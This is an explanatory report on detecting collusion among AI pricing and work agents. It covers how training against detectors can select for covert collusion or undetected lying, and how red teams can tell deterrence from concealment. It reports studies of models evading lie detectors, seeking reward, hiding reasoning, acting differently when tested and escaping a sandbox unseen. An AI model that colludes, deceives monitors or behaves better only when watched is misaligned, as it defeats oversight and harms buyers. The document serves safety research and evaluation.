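| Penalty per alarm | Open collusion | Covert collusion | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 20 | −8.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

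A penalty of 5 makes covert collusion the best choice, while a penalty of 20 makes honest work the best. Honest work beats covert collusion only if the penalty exceeds

3 / (0.2 − 0.02) ≈ 16.7

The 3 is the extra reward for covert collusion, and the bracket is the difference between the two flag rates. Covert collusion overtakes open collusion once the penalty passes about 1.4, so any penalty between 1.4 and 16.7 trains the model towards covert collusion.

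Catching more open collusion doesn't change the upper figure. If the detector caught 40% of covert collusion instead of 20%, a penalty above 7.9 would be enough. If it wrongly flagged 10% of honest work instead of 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 30. If it flags covert collusion no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. A detector that reads only messages has this problem with tacit collusion.

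The example treats all covert collusion as equally easy to detect, but some schemes will be harder to detect than others. A scheme that earns a reward of 8 and raises an alarm only 5% of the time scores 7.0 at a penalty of 20, compared with 5.6 for honest work. The penalty would have to exceed 66.7 for honest work to score higher. Training favours these harder-to-detect schemes, so a catch rate measured before training is likely to be too optimistic. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor may work well early in training and miss the same kind of misbehaviour later.

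### What the model has to try first

Training can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that an observer can judge from the model's answer alone, the equation is

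ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. ΔT is the change in the trait's average level, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

Training can also strengthen a trait that it doesn't directly reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small open model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Penalizing a model for detector alarms could likewise strengthen other habits that happen to accompany unflagged work.

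The next table applies this to the earlier example with a penalty of 5. At the start, half of the model's attempts are honest and nearly all the rest are openly collusive. Each update multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average score and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real updates are more complicated, but they change the shares in the same direction.

| Covert share at the start | Honest after 10 updates | Covert after 10 updates | Honest after 30 updates | Covert after 30 updates |
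|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 59% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 2.7% | 5% | 94% |
| 0% | 67% | 0% | 89% | 0% |

The penalty is too small to deter covert collusion, but it works as intended if the model never tries it. If one attempt in a thousand is covert, the first ten updates look almost as successful, but covert collusion has taken over by the thirtieth. A developer who stopped checking after ten updates would have seen honest work rise from 50% to 65%.

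Soubki and colleagues scored 128 answers per update, so a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers would turn up in only about 12% of updates and might take a while to become common. Over their full run of 100 updates, though, about 13 of the 12,800 scored answers would show it. By comparison, the developer in MacDermott's example needs only five or six verdicts on average to find a model that passes.

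### Training with a lie detector

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating changed its reasoning in ways that avoided the monitor. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) then investigated when training with a detector produces honesty instead of evasion.

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 short conversations. In each, a user asks about facts the model has, and there are two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a probe that recognises lies from a model's activations. Simulated labellers then labelled the rest with the probe's help, preferring a lie to the truth unless the probe flagged it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

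They used these labels to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 by two methods. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model, trained on the labels, scores them. With DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of writing its own. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
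|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers and rarely set off the detector. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave think the difference arises because a model trained with GRPO gets direct feedback on which of its own answers get past the detector.

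The abrupt change comes much earlier than the average payoff would suggest. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Telling the truth earns 1, so an average lie earns less than the truth once p exceeds a third. At a catch rate of 70%, an average lie earns −0.1, but the models still learned to lie because they shifted towards lies the detector missed. Fixed flag rates conceal this problem in the collusion example.

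The results where training produced honest models are also somewhat fragile. An undetected lie earned a higher reward than the truth at every catch rate, so training never removed the reason to lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when the detector caught over 90% of lies, the labels contained too few undetected lies for the scoring model to learn that labellers liked them. When they used a stronger scoring model with access to the true rewards, the same detectors generally led to more lying.

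Lying also depended on the strength of a separate training penalty for drifting from the model's starting version, which was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, whereas a weak one produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong penalty, because recent training methods tend to use weaker ones.

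Developers can catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. In this experiment, a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers caught about 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. The 1% setting was much safer for training, but an operator who uses a detector to block actions may prefer the 0.1% setting, since each false alarm interrupts honest work.

Even the deceptive models remained distinguishable from honest ones. Many of their lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

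The experiment used one set of conversations and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the results showed no clear trend as the models got larger. The detector also evaluated each answer using the original model's activations instead of those of the model being trained. The results may differ when a developer trains a model against a probe of its own internal states.

### A monitor that changes during training

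A detector that stays the same throughout training gives a model time to adapt to the detector's gaps. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Liu (2026) compared a fixed monitor with one that kept changing. Two learning agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or betray each other, and one sent the other symbols from a set of 32. Small programs called observers predicted the second agent's move from the symbols. When the agents earned high rewards but the observers predicted badly, Liu treated this as a sign of hidden coordination.

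The fixed monitor used one observer and fixed thresholds. The changing monitor picked three observers at random from a pool of eight in each round and replaced one of the eight every 100 rounds. It could also withhold rewards or reset part of what the agents had learned. Liu ran each version five times.

| Monitoring | Average joint reward | Difference from no monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.01 | |
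| Fixed | 9.04 | Not significant (p = 0.35) |
| Changing | 9.00 | Not significant (p = 0.85) |
| Very strict | 5.51 | Significant (p < 0.0001) |

Only the very strict version reduced the agents' joint reward, and Liu describes the result as a collapse of the system. Liu concludes that the agents had adapted to the fixed monitor, but a non-significant difference in reward can't show that, and a further test failed to establish that rewards with and without the fixed monitor were equivalent. The paper's literature review also says that the fixed monitor reduced rewards significantly, which contradicts the paper's own results.

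Liu designed the changing monitor to make coordination easier to read, not to reduce joint rewards. In one representative run, the observers' average accuracy rose from 86% with the fixed monitor to 94% with the changing one. Across all five runs, accuracy fell below 10% less often, 31 times instead of 45. The standard deviation of accuracy also fell, from 0.214 to 0.122. But averaging three independent observers would by itself reduce 0.214 to about 0.124, so the agents may have contributed little to that improvement.

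The game also has no buyer or other third party who loses when the agents cooperate, so it can't show whether harmful collusion fell. Changing the detector during training is a reasonable idea, since unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones in the Chilean fish markets, but the game experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader wants. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes two behaviours that people often confuse. In reward hacking, a model scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly. In one of Meinke's examples, a model could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.

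A pricing agent with this motive would refuse to join a cartel whenever it expected a detector to be running. It would earn the same rewards in training as an honest agent, so training would not favour honesty over caution, even with a perfect detector. The two agents would behave differently only where the cautious one thought nobody was checking.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this motive, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law, then checked which preferences it tried to satisfy (explained in vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Later versions sided more with the grader.

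vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and researchers still have to explain why it appeared in one model and not the other.

The variety of the training may be a factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

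Training against collusion detectors in many different markets could teach agents to work out what the detector flags. That habit can earn a reward in every market, while a disguise that works in only one market out of fifty earns a reward in 2% of the tasks. Honest work also carries over to every market, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two habits will spread.

### What must hold for these results to apply to collusion

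Most of this evidence comes from single models that lie or cheat. It applies to colluding agents only if collusion can raise their reward during training, as undetected lies did for Cundy and Gleave's models. Collusion can do this in a market with few sellers if the agents are rewarded for their own or their joint profit. An agent that trains alone, or whose reward falls when buyers pay too much, has much less to gain from colluding.

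The agents must also find a covert scheme together, whereas one model can try a lie by itself. If two agents each independently try their part of a scheme in 1% of attempts, both will do so in only 1 attempt in 10,000. Unrelated models may therefore rarely find a scheme. Copies of one model can learn one more easily because every update changes both of them. If each copy starts to try its part twice as often, the scheme succeeds four times as often, so successes could be rare at first and then increase rapidly.

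Penalties also have to reach the right agents. If a developer penalises only the agent that proposes a cartel, training may produce agents that wait for others to propose one. Penalising everyone involved would penalise honest agents too. In the formula, this raises the flag rate for honest work, which raises the penalty needed to make honesty the more rewarding choice.

Existing collusion detectors may also be too weak. Cundy and Gleave could label lies reliably because each lie contradicted known facts, yet their GRPO models still became deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Mohsin and Rahman's probe for free choices caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the rewards in the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed 3 / (0.45 − 0.01), or about 6.8. For their best detector of public positions, which caught 5%, it would have to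 exceed 75. The necessary penalties would probably be higher, because these calculations don't include adaptation during training.

### Whether to train on the detector at all

MacDermott calls training against a misalignment detector "doomed" and recommends using the detector only to check finished models. If the model learns to get past the detector, the developer gains nothing and can no longer notice the problem. A detector kept out of training can at least show that something has gone wrong.

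*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to a strict division between measures for training and measures for testing. An ordinary training objective already contains many rough measures of good behaviour. The reply argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and that the choice affects how well a developer can check the finished model and how much it costs to start training again.

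The main practical argument for sometimes training on a detector is that discarding the models it flags could waste many training runs. If rewarding agents for profit leads to collusion in almost every run, a developer could discard model after model without finding an honest one. The developer would then have to change the training, and a detector could help guide the change. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that researchers can develop ways to remove misalignment by repeatedly testing them against a detector, or even by training against it, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

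Several of Cundy and Gleave's models became mostly honest, so "doomed" is too strong as a general verdict. But their results also show that the safe conditions may be narrow. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method that doesn't let the model explore, and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model. The second recommendation may be hard to follow for pricing agents, which learn largely by trying out prices. A developer without a strong detector would do better to use the one it has only for testing.

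A developer can also use the verdict without penalizing the model. Hu and colleagues confined what a model learned from flagged cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This prevented cheating, including some that their monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. It is unknown whether the method would work for two agents that learn to collude together.

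Cundy and Gleave also advise developers to keep additional monitors out of training and use them to check whether the model has adapted. These monitors must be able to catch what the training detector misses. For example, if a developer trains agents against a message detector that catches 80 out of 100 covert schemes, the other 20 are the most likely to survive. A second message detector with the same gaps would catch none of those 20, even if it also catches 80 out of 100 overall. A price screen that catches only half of all schemes would catch about 10 of the 20, provided its gaps are unrelated to how the agents word their messages.

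## How a red team can tell deterrence from concealment

A red team attacks a system or safeguard to find its failures before others do. When it tests a collusion detector, it can count how many schemes get past. It also needs to know how agents react to the detector. It can't learn this from the alarms, because they may fall by almost the same amount whether agents stop colluding or hide it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 groups. The red team therefore has to run an experiment and measure collusion without relying on the alarms.

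### Designing the experiment

Suppose a red team has 300 simulated markets, each with its own pricing agents. It randomly assigns 100 markets to have no detector, 100 to have the old detector and 100 to have the new one. Without random assignment, the comparison could mislead, because operators may put their best detectors where they already suspect collusion. The red team should assign whole markets rather than individual agents, since agents in one market react to each other. It should also stop agents from sharing memory or training across markets, or what agents learn in one group will affect another group's results.

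The main outcome should be the harm itself, measured without either detector. This could be how far prices exceed the competitive benchmark, how much value a team of agents loses, or how good the team's work is. The agents also need several rounds to see and respond to earlier penalties. The hake sellers in Chile adapted over several inspections, so a trial with only one inspection would have missed much of the change.

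Finally, the red team needs a second detector that nobody has used to tune the first one or to train the agents. Both detectors should run silently in all 300 markets, including those where the agents face no detector, so that the alarm counts are comparable. The markets where agents face no detector show how many alarms to expect when agents don't react to one, so a lower count elsewhere would show that agents had reacted, though not how.

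A red team also needs enough markets to detect a difference in average prices. If these prices vary by about 0.15 between markets for unrelated reasons, a test with 100 markets per group will usually detect a difference of 0.06. With seven per group, as in Garra's comparison, the difference would have to be about 0.22, or half the gap between competition and full collusion, to be detected as reliably.

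The table compares markets that face the new detector with markets that face the old one.

| Harm to buyers | Alarms from the new detector | Alarms from the second detector | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Fall | Agents collude less |
| Falls a little | Fall | Rise | Some agents stop and others hide, or disguised schemes work less well |
| No change | Fall | Rise or no change | Agents hide their collusion |
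| No change | Fall | Fall | Agents evade both detectors, or prices were high for another reason |
| Rises | Fall | Any | Agents have found a more harmful scheme |
| Falls | No change | No change | The detectors respond to something other than harmful collusion |
| No change | No change | No change | Agents haven't reacted |

Even the first row doesn't prove deterrence, because the agents may have lost the means to collude, as the sellers in the metals market did when the overseer cut their messages short. Adding a group that faces the same penalties but whose messages aren't cut short would help to distinguish deterrence from lost means. The red team can also remove the detector at the end and stop mentioning it. If prices rise again, the threat of a penalty was probably holding them down.

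When both alarm counts fall but the harm doesn't, the detectors can't show how much collusion they are missing. Statisticians often estimate an unseen total from the overlap between two searches, but this assumes that each search's misses are unrelated to the other's. If one detector flags 40 schemes, the other flags 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the usual estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 schemes. If another 50 schemes are invisible to both detectors, the true total is 100 but the lists are the same, and only the prices would reveal the difference.

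### Measuring the loss directly

Nakamura and colleagues built COLOSSEUM to measure collusion by its effect on a team's results. In one of its tasks, agents acting for software engineers choose jobs from a shared list. The team scores higher for taking more jobs and higher-priority ones, and lower when a job goes to someone badly suited to it or when two agents pick the same job. The best possible score is known, so the team's loss can be calculated without relying on what the agents wrote to each other. If the best possible score is 100 and the team gets 88, the loss is 12.

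Careless agents also lose points, so the loss alone doesn't show collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If two suspected colluders each missed out on 1 point and the other agents missed out on 5 each, the pair has an advantage of 4.

In the private-channel test described earlier, the average collusion score of the messages rose by 0.51 across the 19 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. A red team that read only the messages would have reported an increase in collusion that the change in the pair's advantage doesn't confirm.

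Nakamura and colleagues ran another test, close to the design above. They told pairs of GPT-5.4 Mini agents to collude, and ran the same 40 starting situations with and without a monitor that read the private channel and reported any scheme on the team's public message board. With the monitor, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, and the 95% interval for the fall was 0.71 to 6.06. This is good evidence that the monitor worked, because the pair's advantage is measured separately from the monitor's verdict.

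However, the test can't show why it worked. Once the other agents had read the report, they could respond to the scheme, so the colluders may have failed rather than given up. Each agent also made its choices only once, so the colluders had no later round in which to try a disguise. And a smaller advantage for the pair doesn't necessarily mean the team lost less.

In another experiment, hostile agents spread false claims about when a colleague was available. When Nakamura and colleagues gave everyone a correct record, the number of cases in which an agent believed the claim fell from 8 out of 40 to none. The hostile agents still spread about as many false claims as before. The record stopped their method from working without deterring them or driving them to hide.

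COLOSSEUM relies on knowing the best outcome and which agents belong to the suspected group. A red team can build a simulation in which it knows both, but an operator investigating a real system may know neither.

### Using a probe as the second detector

A probe of the agents' internal states is a natural second detector because it can pick up schemes that leave no trace in the text. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether such probes work on unfamiliar tasks. They trained probes on 50 committee scenarios and applied them, without retraining, to tasks such as sabotaged code reviews, slanted news reports and the card game with hidden signals. The best probe methods were almost perfect on the card game, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee task, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

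A probe scores each agent, and the red team has to combine these scores into a verdict on the group. It could, for example, look at the most suspicious agent or search for a pair that stands out from the rest. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, since the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs are. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, a method that assumes two colluders broke down for larger groups. A red team should therefore choose its method before it sees the results, or it may pick whichever one supports the conclusion it expected.

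Repeated checks also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest groups in each round, and the errors are independent, it will have flagged 18% of them at least once after 20 rounds. Rose and colleagues describe a way to prevent this. The detector starts with an evidence score of 1. Each round, it multiplies the score by

(probability of what it observed if the agents are colluding) / (probability if they are honest)

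If the agents are honest, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many rounds there are. This guarantee holds only if the red team has an accurate model of honest behaviour, and confirming collusion this way usually takes longer.

Mohsin and Rahman's main finding, that probes mostly detect the instruction to collude, is a problem for this experiment. A red team often has to tell agents to collude, and an agent that is later deterred has still received the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe flagged 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction, but also 59% of the groups that received it but made no private deal and did not vote for the colluders' option. At those rates, if a better detector led 50 out of 100 colluding groups to stop, the probe's alarms would fall from 90 to about 75, or by 17%, although collusion had halved. An evaluator could easily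 mistake this deterrence for concealment.

Other flaws can make a detector look better than it is. NARCBench scores its committee scenarios after the vote, when the outcome is already in the record. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and finds nothing before it. When two language models judged the transcripts before the vote instead of after it, their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67. A program given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee separated colluders from agents that had not been told to collude with an AUROC of 0.88. Against agents that had been told to collude and refused, its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

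The probe's recall fell from 87% to 71% when Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Most of the loss occurred because scores fell for all agents, including honest ones, and resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of it. So the second detector may raise fewer alarms because of the warning itself. The red team can check this by giving honest groups the same warning and using their scores to set the threshold.

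Mohsin and Rahman recommend nine checks, among them scoring before the outcome, including agents that refuse, and testing agents that acquired their goal through training and have no instruction to detect. Their probe separated agents of this last kind from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. Probes do worse on collusion that develops without any instruction. Rose and colleagues found only partial success there, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on one set of openly colluding agents, where a simple word-counting program reached 0.89. A red team would therefore benefit from using a simple text detector alongside the probe.

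### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the red team runs 300 independent trials and finds no collusion. If agents collude at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If agents collude in about 1% of cases, a red team has a 5% chance of seeing no collusion in 300 trials. After 300 clean trials, the 95% confidence limit is therefore about 1%, so agents may still collude in up to 1,000 of 100,000 tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. Nakamura and colleagues' result of 0 false beliefs out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

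In the earlier training example, a rate of one in a thousand was enough for covert collusion to take over, and a red team running 300 trials would miss collusion that rare 74% of the time.

The 1% limit also depends on the trials being independent. A red team might run ten market scenarios 30 times each, but if agents always behave the same way in a given scenario, it has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%. Even with 300 independent trials, the limit doubles to about 2% if prices reveal only half of the schemes.

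Measuring false-alarm rates requires large samples for the same reason. Mohsin and Rahman point out that one false alarm in 80 honest episodes is already a rate above 1%. To measure recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they used 3,894 episodes without collusion, and even that many allowed only about four false alarms.

These limits apply only to the kinds of collusion that the red team gave agents a chance to try. If the agents could exchange messages but never set prices, 300 clean trials provide no evidence about tacit collusion. The results also depend on how the red team prepares its attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one monitor missed at most 0.5% of successful sabotage in standard tests but up to 23% when researchers prepared the attacks more carefully.

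### When agents suspect a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At that rate, only 12 of 300 clean trials would be free of stated suspicion, and 12 clean trials are compatible with a collusion rate of up to 22%. Suspicion could also increase collusion, if agents think the market is a game in which collusion harms nobody.

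AISI has also found that models are becoming harder to monitor. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that monitorability depends on and concluded that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

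According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in normal use.

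In a separate test, AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. It was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

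These tests involved single models, so they don't show how well groups can hide collusion. But they show that a red team can't rely on results from an older model, and that reading agents' reasoning will reveal less if the agents can plan without writing anything down. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so a red team has reason to include markets where the agents see no sign of a detector.

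Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether their agents suspected a test, but they used realistic workplace tasks with live interaction, which earlier research links to less suspicion. A red team could run two versions of the same market, one with more signs of a test than the other. If agents collude at the same rate in both, suspicion probably doesn't explain the result.

Operators could also run the experiment on real systems by adding a new detector to a random half of their markets and comparing what buyers pay in each half. The other half should keep the existing detector so that no buyer loses protection. Outside researchers would need much more access for this than they usually get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' suspicion of tests as one reason that examining only the final version of a model is not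 enough, and argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could test versions of a model from before and after the developer trained it against a detector.

### Testing measures from human markets

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures used against human collusion into five groups: penalties, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance. They propose versions of each for AI agents, but their paper is conceptual, and they call for experiments to find out which ones are effective.

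Audits are probably the easiest to test. A red team could audit two groups of markets the same number of times, one only after alarms and the other at random times. Idowu and colleagues expect random audits to make it harder for agents to limit their good behavior to times when they predict scrutiny, much as unpredictable inspections seemed to do in Chile. If one group were audited more often, a difference in prices might only reflect the extra auditing.

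Leniency is harder to test because agents may exploit it. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, under which a platform promises extra revenue to the first seller that undercuts a cartel, but only if the others retaliate by cutting their own prices. In theory, every seller then wants to cut first, so the platform never has to pay. In practice, agents might collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect rewards. Suppose the agent that reports a scheme receives 15, its partner pays a penalty of 5, and the operator takes back whatever the scheme earned. The pair still gains 10 each time. This stops being profitable only if the reward is no larger than the penalty.

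The number of collusion reports from agents is a poor measure of success, just as the number of leniency applicants was for human cartels. A red team should instead measure how much buyers save, minus the cost of rewards for reporting. It should also test agents that were never told to collude because, as Idowu and colleagues note, agents that have learned to coordinate without recognising it as collusion may have nothing to report.

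Market designers can also hide rivals' individual prices, delay feedback, or mix agents built on different models. These changes can hinder useful cooperation, so the experiment needs honest groups under the same rules. If a restriction saves buyers 5 in overcharges but costs honest teams 8 in lost work, it does more harm than good. Measures can also undermine each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication might make it harder for agents to report a scheme. A red team could test for this by comparing four groups of markets, with neither measure, only the first, only the second, and both.

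Idowu and colleagues also list open problems, some of which a red team can avoid in an experiment but an operator can't. For example, it is often hard to tell which agent caused a collusive outcome. An operator needs to know this to penalize agents fairly, but a red team can compare whole markets without knowing it. A red team can also let developers replace sanctioned agents with slightly altered copies in only some markets, to see how much of the deterrent effect remains.

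The hardest problem is distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation in tasks with no competitive benchmark. For these tasks, the red team must first measure how honest groups behave, and may find that their behavior varies too much to provide a clear standard.

### Whether red-teaming teaches agents to hide

Red-teaming resembles the selection process described in the concealment view. The team tries many attacks, drops the ones the detector catches and keeps the rest, so it ends up with schemes that the detector misses. A critic could argue that red-teaming therefore creates the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

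A red team's collection of attacks can make models more likely to use them, depending on what happens to the collection. If the red team tests a fixed model and then deletes the agents' memories, the attacks exist only in its records, and the deployed model is no more likely to use them. New models may become more likely to use them if a developer trains them on those records or rewards them for passing the same tests. Publishing the attacks in detail carries a similar risk, because later models may learn from them, much as the Japanese firms may have learned from their letters. If the red team trains its own attacking agents, nobody should deploy them or use their output as training data.

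The attacks can also distort the next evaluation if developers have already used them to improve the detector. Suppose a red team finds 100 kinds of scheme and gives the developers 70 of them to work on. The improved detector then catches 95% of those 70 but only 60% of the 30 that the team held back. The 60% figure better predicts how the detector will handle a new scheme, but only until the developers have used those 30 as well.

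For the same reason, a red team's success rate doesn't show how often agents would collude on their own. A team that finds ten schemes in 10,000 attempts has shown gaps in the detector, but agents in a real market might never try any of those schemes, or might use one constantly because it is profitable. The deliberate search for attacks measures how badly the detector can fail, so the randomised experiment is still needed to measure how agents respond. An operator who skipped the search to avoid creating new attacks would also learn less about the gaps that agents could find for themselves.
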